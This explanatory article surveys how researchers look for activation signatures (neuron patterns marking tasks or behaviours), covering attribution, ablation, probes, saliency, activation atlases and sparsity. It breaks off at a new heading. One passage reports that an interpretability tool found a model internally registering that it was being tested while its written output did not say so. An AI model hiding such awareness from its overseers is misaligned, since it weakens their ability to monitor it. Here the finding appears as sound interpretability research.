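# Activation signatures in neural networks: whether patterns of neuron activity tell tasks and behaviours apart

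## Neurons, activations and what a signature would have to show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many small computing units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a single number, called its activation. For any given input, some neurons have large activations and others have activations of zero or close to it, and this pattern changes when the input changes.

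An observer might be able to tell from a network's pattern of activations whether it is adding numbers, translating, recalling a fact or making one up. An activation signature is a pattern of activations, or a set of neurons, proposed as the mark of a particular task or behaviour. Whether such signatures are reliable depends a good deal on the kind of pattern and on which checks its discoverers ran.

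*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Jiwei Li et al., 2015) plotted the values of individual neurons in language models to see how the models build phrases out of words. *Convergent Learning* (Yixuan Li et al., 2015) compared neurons across separately trained image networks. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Amirata Ghorbani et al., 2019) used an algorithm to find the visual concepts, such as a wheel or a police logo, that are important for an image classifier's predictions. *Neuron Shapley* (Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, 2020) scored each neuron by its contribution to a network's performance. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Zonglin Li et al., 2023) measured how few neurons are active at once in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

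### Inside one block of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Most signature studies of language models examine neurons in the middle of the MLP block.

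In its older and simpler form, the block does its work in two steps:

a = σ(Kᵀx)

output = Va

Here x is the list of numbers for one token. The matrix K holds one column of input weights, k, for each neuron. Each neuron multiplies the entries of x by the matching entries of k, adds up the results, and applies the function σ to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation, and a is the list of all the activations. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the second step, each neuron multiplies its column of output weights, v, by its activation, and the block adds up the resulting columns.

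Four neurons are enough to see this happen. Take x = (2, 1):

| Neuron | Input weights k | Weighted sum k·x | Activation a | Output weights v | Contribution a × v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (−1, 2) | (−3, 6) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The output is (−1, 6). Neurons 2 and 4 are inactive, so removing them would not change the output for this input. If the input is (−1, 2) instead, the activations become (0, 0, 1, 3) and the output becomes (−1, 11). Neuron 3 is active for both inputs, neuron 1 only for the first, and neuron 4 only for the second.

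Blocks in real models work the same way but have many more neurons. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small language model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 such neurons in each, or 348,160 in total.

For ReLU networks the meaning of "active" is clear: Zonglin Li and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its activation is strictly above zero. Unfortunately, most current language models do not use ReLU. They use gated blocks, in which two sets of input weights work side by side. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write the gated version as

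output = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

where W_u, W_g and W_d are weight matrices, ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and σ is usually a smooth relative of ReLU such as SiLU or GELU. The variant with SiLU, known as SwiGLU, is the most widely adopted one according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. The trouble is that SiLU turns −1 into roughly −0.27, where ReLU would give a clean zero. In a gated model hardly any neuron is ever exactly silent, so "active" has to mean "above some cutoff", and a person has to choose the cutoff.

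The neuron is still easy to locate. Its activation is one entry in the list that goes into the last matrix, W_d, and *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures activations there in Llama and Qwen models. Other papers use the word "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron. In image networks the usual unit is a filter, a neuron that the network applies at every position of the image, and Yixuan Li and colleagues treat "filter", "channel", "unit" and "neuron" as synonyms.

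### What people call a signature

The simplest candidate signature is a list of the active neurons. In the toy block, that list is {1, 3} for the first input and {3, 4} for the second. For a whole task, researchers run many prompts, rank the neurons by how strongly they respond overall, and keep those at the top. Kabakibo and colleagues, who want to fit language models onto small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs, keep the top 40% in each layer. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), a study of training one model on several domains, averages the size of each activation over tokens and then over examples, and keeps the top 10%.

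The usual way to compare two such lists is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The toy lists share one neuron out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. Whether an overlap is high depends heavily on the cutoff. Two lists drawn at random would overlap by about 0.25 if each contained 40% of the neurons, but by about 0.05 if each contained 10%. An overlap of 0.25 could therefore be due to chance in a study with a 40% cutoff, but would be well above chance in one with a 10% cutoff.

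A list also discards how strongly each neuron was active. The vector of average activations keeps this information, and for the two toy inputs it is (1, 0, 2, 1.5). Researchers normally subtract a baseline from this average, since much of it may be common to all text. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) defines a task vector as the model's average internal state on that task minus the overall average. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same idea to character traits such as "acerbic". It takes the average activation over responses that express the trait and subtracts the average over responses prompted to avoid it. Both papers average the model's hidden states (the residual stream in the second paper) rather than its MLP neurons. The result is a direction, a particular mixture of thousands of numbers, which may not correspond to any short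 list of neurons.

Both of these signatures record activity, but a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. A third kind of signature is therefore the set of neurons with high attribution scores, which measure each neuron's contribution to the output. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, start from pairs of prompts with one small change that alters the correct answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiply the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's preference for one answer over the other changes with that neuron's activation. The signature of the task is the top 0.1% of neurons by this score.

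The toy block shows how much these scores can differ from a list of active neurons. Suppose we are interested in the second number in the output, which was 6 for the first input and 11 for the second. Neuron 1 changes by 2 between the inputs, but its output weight for that number is 0, so it scores 0. Neuron 3 scores (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, and neuron 4 scores (0 − 3) × 3 = −9. Neuron 4 has the largest score in absolute size even though it was silent on the first input, and one of the two neurons active on that input scores 0. The scores add up to −5, which equals the difference between the outputs, 6 − 11. In a real model the sum would not match exactly, because the method treats the later layers as linear when they are not.

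The exact alternative is to swap each neuron's activation in turn and rerun the model. As Michael Li and Nishant Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, this takes a separate run for every component, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore score all the neurons with a method that needs less compute, then check the top-scoring group by ablation.

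Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average, or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. For the first toy input, the output was (−1, 6). Setting neuron 3 to zero changes the output to (2, 0). Setting it to 2, its average over the two inputs, gives (0, 4), and using its value from the second input gives (1, 2). Arora and colleagues warn that zeros may put the network into a state unlike any it normally reaches. Ghorbani and Zou use the average for a similar reason, though they call it "zeroing out".

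The other standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "this is a translation prompt", from the activations alone. A probe that predicts accurately is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sajjad and colleagues add that a probe may memorise its training examples.

### Tasks and behaviours

Answering a history question, such as "In which year did Constantinople fall to the Ottomans?", is a task. A language model can show different behaviours within that task. It may answer truthfully with the right year, 1453, or it may invent a year and state it just as confidently, which researchers call hallucination.

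Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, built an experiment on this distinction. They sampled several responses to each of a set of trivia questions, labelled the responses as faithful or hallucinated, and trained a probe to find the neurons that separate the two. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, made a similar comparison for semantic search. They prompted models to name as many animals as they could, then compared the moments when a model stays within a category, such as sea animals, with the moments when it jumps to a new one.

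Signatures of behaviour ought to be harder to find than signatures of tasks. Sums contain digits and history questions contain names and dates, so almost any measurement inside the network will tell them apart, if only because the words are different. Within a single task most of that easy help is gone. (Not all of it, though: the questions a model gets wrong may be more obscure than the ones it gets right, and a neuron could be tracking obscurity.)

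### Four tests

A signature should recur across examples of its task. Averaging can hide a failure to recur, because ranking neurons by their average over a thousand prompts always produces a top 10%, even if hardly any two prompts share many top neurons. Li and Subramani avoid this by finding the top-scoring neurons for each example separately. They keep the neurons that appear in at least half of these sets, then measure how much of each example's set these shared neurons cover.

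The pattern should also differ from the patterns of other tasks. If a neuron is active on all English text, its activity recurs perfectly but doesn't help identify the task. The difficulty of this test depends on which tasks are compared, since telling arithmetic from poetry is much easier than telling addition from subtraction.

The pattern should also matter causally, so ablating it should hurt performance on the task. Removing enough of any network will damage it, so the result needs a control. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of the same size and mix of component types, drawn from outside the signature. They subtract the accuracy left after removing the signature from the accuracy left after removing the control, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 76% without the control set and 40% without the signature, the effect is (76 − 40)/80 = 0.45. Running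 the same ablation on other tasks also helps with the previous test, because neurons that every task needs would look essential to each of them.

Finally, the pattern should hold on tasks and prompts that were not used to find it. With 348,160 neurons and perhaps two thousand labelled examples, some neurons will match the labels by chance. An easier test uses new examples of the same kind, as when Li and Subramani find their sets on 1,000 examples and measure accuracy on 200 others. A harder test uses different kinds of examples, as when Gao and colleagues trained their probe on general trivia, then tested it on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist.

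A set of neurons can do well on some of these tests and still not be the distinct group its name suggests. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for hallucination neurons in two small models. The neurons they found predicted hallucination on answers outside the training data, and suppressing them had a small but statistically significant effect on accuracy, of 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other. But when they repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B on resampled versions of the same training data, the resulting sets had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. This type of probe tends to pick one neuron more or less arbitrarily from a group of near-duplicates and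 ignore the rest, so other neurons could have taken the place of many of those selected.

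## What pictures of activations show

The simplest way to look for an activation signature is to plot the activations and see whether anything stands out. Jiwei Li and colleagues did this with networks that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Their training data, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains 11,855 sentences and the phrases inside them, 215,154 in all, each labelled from very negative to very positive.

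The networks were recurrent, meaning that they process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. Each word has its own list of 60 numbers, called an embedding, and the network's running state is another list of 60. At word t, the simplest of the networks computes

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + V e_t)

where e_t is the word's embedding, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous word, W and V are weight matrices, and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word, a final layer turns the state into a label. The group also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state survives each step, and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. The simple network picked the right one of five labels for 42.9% of sentences, the LSTM for 46.9% and the bidirectional LSTM for 48.8%. On the easier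 question of positive or negative, all three were right 85% to 88% of the time.

### Heatmaps and t-SNE maps

A heatmap can show sixty activation values at once by drawing each as a coloured bar, so two phrases can be compared one above the other. When Li and colleagues added intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" to a phrase, a few dimensions became stronger. The effect of negation was less clear, but some dimensions flipped fairly consistently. The researchers concluded that certain dimensions mark negation and intensification.

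The dimensions that moved may instead track how positive the phrase is, since these networks learned only sentiment, and "not" and "incredibly" both change the sentiment of a phrase. Comparing "not good" with "not bad" could test this. A dimension that marks negation should move the same way in both, while a sentiment dimension should move in opposite directions. The treebank had plenty of phrases to count, but the paper gives selected examples, so it is hard to know how often the pattern holds.

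The same paper also uses t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. "Not good" and "not nice" landed among the negative words, and "not bad" also landed nearer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Li and colleagues take this asymmetry, which linguists have long discussed in English, as a sign that the network had not learned one fixed operation for "not". Whole clauses behaved similarly. Adding "although it had bad acting" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region, but adding a concession to "I hate the movie" barely moved it.

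These maps cannot preserve every distance, because t-SNE reduces 60 dimensions to two. It is designed to keep close neighbours close, so the position of "not bad" among negative words probably reflects similar activations, but the distance between two far-apart clusters may mean very little. Measuring distances in the original 60 dimensions would avoid this problem.

Another picture shows the LSTM's state at each word of two sentences built around "though", one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring". Many of the 60 dimensions stayed close to zero, and the two sentences differed in only a few, despite their opposite sentiments. Li and colleagues suggest that 60 dimensions are more than the task needs, and cite earlier work on the same treebank in which 25 to 35 worked best. This is the paper's closest result to a signature, since a few units distinguish two behaviours of the network,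 but it comes from only two sentences.

### Saliency, and the sentence that broke it

A heatmap of activations leaves out whether a number affects the answer. To get at this, Li and colleagues borrowed a method from computer vision called first-derivative saliency. Let S_c be the network's score for label c, and let e be one number in a word's embedding. The saliency of that number is

S(e) = |∂S_c/∂e|

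which is how fast the score changes when e changes slightly, ignoring the direction. Strictly speaking this is a picture of the inputs, since it scores the dimensions of the word embeddings and not the neurons further in.

On two example sentences, the saliency maps look like sensible explanations. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had high saliency in all three networks, and the other words had almost none in the bidirectional LSTM. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out in the simple network, but irrelevant words also had a good deal of saliency.

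Then the group tried "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but all the saliency fell on "the plot is interesting" and practically none on "I hate the movie". The network confidently answered positive when given only "though the plot is interesting", so the first clause must have been responsible for the negative verdict. Someone who saw only the map would have guessed that the network had forgotten that clause and would call the sentence positive.

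Li and colleagues blame the derivative, which is only a rough guide to a word's contribution when the network is highly non-linear. A small example shows how badly it can go wrong. Suppose the score for "negative" is

score = tanh(3a) − tanh(0.5b)

where a is 1 if the sentence contains "hate" and 0 if not, and b does the same for "interesting". With both words present, the score is 0.995 − 0.462 = 0.533, so the network answers "negative".

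| Word | Saliency | Score if the word is removed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 0.03 | −0.462 | −0.995 |
| interesting | 0.39 | 0.995 | +0.462 |

"Interesting" has about 13 times the saliency of "hate", yet removing "hate" changes the score more than twice as much and flips the answer. The reason is that tanh flattens out for large inputs. "Hate" has already pushed its term almost to the maximum of 1, so a little more or less of it makes no difference, and the derivative registers only a little more or less. In a linear network this could not happen, because the slope would be the same all the way from 0 to 1. The real network has tanh at every step, and the influence of "hate" has to pass through seven more words before the end of the sentence, so something like this could well have occurred. (The absolute value doesn't help either, since it hides that "interesting" was pushing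 the other way.)

The other networks gave different maps for the same sentence. The LSTM emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".

Li and colleagues also drew saliency maps for an autoencoder, a network that encodes a sentence as a list of numbers and then tries to reproduce the sentence from it. They trained it on 4 million English sentences, with 1,000 numbers per word. When the network was about to produce "hate", the saliency was concentrated around "hate" in the input. Later in the sentence, the input mattered less. When the network was about to produce "boring", the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", had more saliency than "boring" in the input. This seems plausible, but given the previous example, it would be worth deleting "boring" from the input to see whether the output changes.

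Their last method needs no derivatives. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a sentence and measures how far each word is from that average. Sentiment words stood out here too, presumably because training had pushed them away from ordinary words. The method only works if the network learned its embeddings from scratch. It also doesn't use the network's answer, so it would give the same map whether the answer was right or wrong.

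*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) uses grammar to measure how often saliency maps mislead. After "the consultant that loves the parents", a singular verb should depend on "consultant", so a saliency method passes if it scores "consultant" above "parents". If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, the method should score "parents" higher. Picking at random would pass about half the time. The plain derivative passed 29% to 45% of the time for an LSTM on four datasets, which is worse than guessing, and 55% to 78% of the time for a transformer.

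Two modified versions of the plain derivative did much better. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the derivatives. It passed 78% to 98% of the time for the LSTM and 84% to 99% for the transformer. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the toy example this gives exactly 0.995 for "hate" and −0.462 for "interesting", because the path includes the steep part of the curve. In Ding and Koehn's tests it usually beat the plain derivative, though by less than SmoothGrad in most cases. Passing the test only means that a method's results match human grammar, and a model may get its verbs right in some other way. But all three methods were explaining the same predictions, so the models alone can't explain the plain derivative's poor results. For images, tiny changes to the picture can also produce a very different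 saliency map.

### From looking to removing

A year later, members of the same group gave up on derivatives. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, call the linear assumption behind the 2015 maps "overly strong". Their alternative, which they call erasure, is ablation with zeros. For a dimension d, the importance is the average over examples of

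I(d) = (S(without d) − S) / S

where S is now the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a larger S means a worse prediction. (The paper prints the two terms on top in the opposite order, but its tables count damage as positive, as this version does.) If erasing d lowers the probability of the right label from 0.9 to 0.5, S rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the importance is 5.6. A drop from 0.99 to 0.9 scores even higher, at 9.5, so the measure gives a lot of weight to examples on which the network was nearly certain.

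The erasure experiments covered eight tasks on single words or words in context, including parts of speech, names, prefixes and sentiment. The inputs were ready-made embeddings with 50 dimensions. With the GloVe embeddings, dimension 31 was by far the most important on almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became the most important. When they removed both, importance spread across the remaining dimensions.

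Removing one or both of the two dimensions hardly changed accuracy. For parts of speech, it was 91.2% with all dimensions, 91.5% without dimension 31 and 91.4% without either of the two. Both dimensions track how common a word is. That information is useful for many tasks, but the remaining dimensions could mostly supply it. Only predicting word frequency itself got noticeably worse, with its error rising from 0.349 to 0.413.

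This result is a problem for the idea of a task signature. Dimension 31 mattered causally to the trained networks, but it mattered for nearly every task, so it could not tell one from another. It was also unnecessary, since networks retrained without it did just as well. The other set of embeddings, word2vec, was more promising, because part-of-speech tagging and phrase chunking shared one important dimension, while name recognition, prefixes and suffixes shared two others. Erasing neurons inside the part-of-speech network showed that importance was more evenly spread in the higher layers, where losing any one neuron did less harm.

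Erasure also works on words, and removing a word sometimes improves the network's prediction. "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is a very positive line, and the bidirectional LSTM did better on it without "bonehead". A second network learned by trial and error, on hotel reviews, to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the original network's decision. It received a reward whenever its deletions flipped the original network's rating, and a bigger reward for deleting fewer words. This method can find combinations of words that erasing one word at a time would miss.

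### Atlases of image networks

Sixty dimensions and three sentences are manageable by eye. A large image network has thousands of neurons and may see a million photographs, so its pictures have to summarise. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, took a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and ran them through a network called InceptionV1. From each photograph they recorded the activations at one random position in a chosen layer. An algorithm similar to t-SNE, called UMAP, arranged the million lists of activations on a flat map. The researchers then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image that would produce roughly that average in the network. (Ghorbani and Zou later drew their high-scoring filters with a related technique, Deep Dream.)

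The result is a sort of atlas, with regions for fur, water, fruit, lettering and people. In a middle layer, the regions that most supported the class "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The atlas also showed a combination of neurons that seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Researchers call a single neuron polysemantic when it responds to unrelated things like these.

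Carter and colleagues then tested what they thought they saw, which most visualisation papers don't do. They predicted that if the network confuses stitching with teeth, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should make the network label it a great white shark, and it did. They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the patches changed the answer to the predicted class about 40% of the time. This rose to about half when they could choose the best corner and size for each patch. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that a patch wasn't working merely by covering part of the photograph.

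The atlas suggested the idea about baseballs, and tests on about 10,000 altered photographs showed that it mattered and how often. Without those tests, the explanation about the shark's teeth would have remained a guess. The atlas also depends on which photographs go into it, the UMAP settings and the grid size. Carter and colleagues add that atlases of two slightly different networks are very hard to compare, which is a serious limitation for finding the same signature in different networks.

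Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, also followed an atlas with an experiment. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the narrow network, the images that most strongly activated single neurons looked like digits. In the wide network they had no clear shape, so someone looking for signatures one neuron at a time would have found very little. But the atlas, which draws combinations of neurons, showed clear digits and even separated fours with a closed top from the rest. This suggested that the wide layer was storing extra detail, spread over many neurons. To test this idea on two other image sets, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on a new task. Wider networks did much better on the new task, even though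 width made almost no difference on the old one.

### Summit and Neural Activation Patterns

The atlas mixes all classes together, whereas the tool presented in *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) analyses each class separately, using about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, it finds the most active channels in a layer. It then counts how many photographs in each class had a given channel among their most active. It does something similar for the connections between layers. The user sees a map of all 1,000 classes and, for any one class, a diagram of its main channels and the strongest links between them.

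The diagram for the tench, a fish, was full of fingers, hands and people, and nothing resembling a fish appeared until a middle layer. Hohman and colleagues checked the photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a catch. The diagram for the lionfish, a fish with venomous spines that people do not normally hold, contained no people.

In Summit, five channels were highly active on practically every photograph, and one of them responded to the frame of the image. These channels ranked as important for many classes until the researchers excluded them and reran the analysis. The results also depend on the layer. The class "horsecart" resembled machines such as threshers in early layers, oxen and bison in the middle layers, and machines again at the end.

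In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) grouped images by a network's responses, without starting from any classes. Their method takes a whole layer's response to each image, scales every neuron to a common range, and clusters the images with similar responses. It does this before any reduction to two dimensions, so it avoids the distortions of t-SNE and UMAP. The user sees each group as a set of images, together with the activations behind it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer already separated upright digits from those leaning left or right.

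The groups depend on how the method summarises each neuron's activation over the image. In an early layer of one network, grouping by peak activation alone put photographs with an artificial white background together with photographs that merely had bright areas. With the average instead, the white backgrounds fell into three groups, and with both the average and the spread, most of them fell into one. Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to name some of the groups, and they mostly agreed. Their agreement is encouraging, but people can agree on a name for a set of photographs even when the network grouped them for some other reason. Bäuerle and colleagues also say that the patterns vary with the images supplied and cannot be used to evaluate a network quantitatively.

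Their method also found the people holding fish in a different network, so there is now decent evidence that hands and tench are linked in these networks' activations. It is still unclear how much the hands affect the networks' answers. Testing this would require cropping out the hands, or ablating the hand channels, and counting how many tench the network still recognises.

### What researchers use in 2026

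For language models, searchable databases and text have largely replaced maps. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for browsing the insides of models, announced in November that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, still uses diagrams. They map the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt, much as Summit maps the links behind a class.

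Researchers still use first derivatives, but now average them. The Jacobian lens uses tables of derivatives, averaged over many positions in text, to read out the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy derivatives at some positions spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster, and gives the bad clusters little weight.

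Another approach is to have a model describe the activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a description, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information. They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the descriptions mentioned that the model was being tested but its written output did not.

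A written description of an activation is far easier to read than a heatmap of 60 coloured bars, but it can also be wrong. Training rewards descriptions for being good enough to rebuild the activation, and does not explicitly reward them for being true. The researchers therefore checked their main cases with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

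## How sparse activations are, and whether sparsity divides the work by task

In the film-review network that Jiwei Li and colleagues plotted, many of the 60 dimensions stayed close to zero. Similarly, only a few percent of the neurons in some large transformers are active at a time. A network can have few active neurons without dividing them by task, although this sparsity does make task signatures look plausible, since arithmetic could be using one small group of neurons and translation another. Researchers also use "sparse" for properties unrelated to how many neurons are active.

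### Three meanings of "sparse"

Activation sparsity means that only a small share of neurons are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most connections between neurons have a weight of zero. Attribution scores can also be sparse, with a few neurons scoring high and the rest close to zero, as Ghorbani and Zou found in image networks.

In the four-neuron toy block, 12 of the 16 weights are non-zero, but only two neurons are active on either input. The active neurons differ slightly from those with non-zero attribution scores.

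Weights stay fixed after training, activations change with every input, and attribution scores depend on both the input and the output being explained. So sparsity in one is weak evidence of sparsity in the others. An ordinary transformer has almost no zero weights, but it may have very few active neurons.

### Sparsity in ReLU transformers

Zonglin Li and colleagues measured activation sparsity in two transformers. They trained T5, a language model, to fill in gaps in web text, and ViT, an image classifier, on 14 million photographs in about 21,000 classes. Both used ReLU, so an inactive neuron's output was exactly zero. ViT normally uses GELU, but replacing it with ReLU lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The "Base" versions have 3,072 neurons in each MLP block.

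Before training, about half of the activations were non-zero. This is expected, because random weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. After training, about 3.0% were non-zero in T5-Base (roughly 90 neurons per block) and 6.3% in ViT-B/16 (roughly 190). Individual layers of T5 ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the first and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones. Text from outside the training data gave nearly the same percentages.

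Li and colleagues counted how often each neuron in T5's first layer was active over 409,600 tokens, to check whether the 3% average came from the same 90 neurons being active on everything while the rest did nothing. A few were active about half of the time, but around 93.5% were active less than 10% of the time. Even the least active neuron responded to about 0.001% of tokens, or about four, so none was dead (never active). The other layers looked similar.

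The set of active neurons therefore changes from token to token, as it must if a list of active neurons is to serve as a signature. But the changes could depend on the word, the topic or the grammar, and counts like these cannot separate those effects from the effect of the task.

Larger models had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% active, while no layer of the shallower models fell that low. Wider layers also had a smaller percentage of active neurons, but more active neurons in total.

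The group also trained transformers in which each block keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 64 was enough for T5 to come close to its normal performance, and 256 was enough for ViT. On a smaller set of photographs, a ViT limited to 128 had 74.83% accuracy, compared with 74.85% for the ordinary one. When 80% of the training labels were random, the limit raised accuracy from 25.4% to 30.8%. But these networks may have adapted to the limit during training, so the small activations in an ordinary network could still be useful.

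### Sparsity when there is nothing to learn

If sparsity came from the structure of tasks, it should disappear when the training data have no structure. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the structure from ViT's training data in several ways.

| Training data | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, real labels | 6.3% on average |
| Real photographs, random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
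| Random pixels in place of photographs | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | Roughly 10% to 20% in the middle layers, fewer in the first four |

A network trained on photographs with random labels can still memorise which label goes with which photograph. If the pixels are random too and the supply of images is endless, no image repeats, so the network can't memorise the labels and can do no better than make the same prediction for every image. Even then, the share of active neurons fell far below its initial 50%.

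The data affected how sparse the activations became. With fully random labels, for example, the early layers became sparser than usual and the later ones denser. But most of the drop did not require meaningful labels, natural images or the capacity to fit the data.

The researchers suspect that the training process itself is responsible, and they prove part of this for the very first step. Consider the end of a network, where the activations a pass through output weights V to give the output Va. With y as the correct answer, the squared error is ½‖Va − y‖². For an active neuron i with output weights v_i, the derivative of the error is

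∂(error)/∂a_i = Σ_j a_j (v_i · v_j) − v_i · y

Before training, the output weights are random. They average zero and are unrelated to each other and to y. Averaged over all the random weights that the network could have started with, every term cancels except the one where j = i:

average derivative = a_i × average of ‖v_i‖²

This is always positive, so lowering the activation lowers the error on average, and training pushes it down.

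For example, a single neuron might have an activation of 0.5 and an output weight that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, when the correct output is 1. If the weight is +1, the output is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.5, so training raises the activation. If the weight is −1, the output is −0.5 and the derivative is 1.5, so training lowers the activation three times as strongly. The average derivative is 0.5, which matches the formula, so on average training lowers the activation. An untrained neuron mostly adds noise to the output, and lowering its activation quickly reduces the error. The same holds for cross-entropy, the error measure that language models normally use.

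The proof applies only at the start of training, because after the first update the output weights are no longer independent of the correct answers. It also doesn't explain why T5 settled at 3% rather than 20%. In practice the percentage kept falling for a while before levelling off, but the reason is less certain.

The random-data experiments matter more for task signatures than the proof does, because a network with no meaningful task still ended up with few active neurons. A low percentage of active neurons is therefore not by itself evidence that a network has task-specific neurons.

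### From single tokens to whole texts

A task usually lasts for many tokens, so the number of neurons active over a whole text also matters. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, studied a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted the neurons active on a single token, at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

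| Layer | One token | One sequence | One batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers look much the same on a single token. Across many tokens, the same small set of neurons was active repeatedly in the first layer, while nearly all neurons in the last layer were active, each of them rarely. In the fifth layer, 90% of the neurons that were active at all in a sequence were active on 20 or fewer of its 512 tokens.

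Outside the first layer, more than half of the neurons were active at least once in a typical sequence. A list of every neuron active during a task would therefore be a nearly useless signature, even in a very sparse network. Ranking the neurons by how strongly they respond avoids this problem.

The first layer also had many dead or nearly dead neurons. On the first batch of training, 97% of its neurons were active, but 84% had switched off by the end. This conflicts with the finding that T5's first layer had none. Wild and Anderson's smaller sample of tokens can't explain the difference. In T5, 99% of neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens, so nearly all of them would have been active about 80 times or more in a batch of 8,192.

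The learning rate, which sets how large each training update is, probably explains some of the difference. When the researchers cut it to a third, the first layer used 37% of its neurons in a batch instead of 13%. The width of the layer seems to matter less. Another model they trained, with only 7,455 neurons in the first layer, still used 18% of them.

Most of the inactive neurons were unnecessary. About 5% of the way through training, the researchers permanently silenced every neuron that was inactive in a batch, around 30% of the total. The rest of training went just as well as before. When they silenced the same number of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

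### Models without exact zeros

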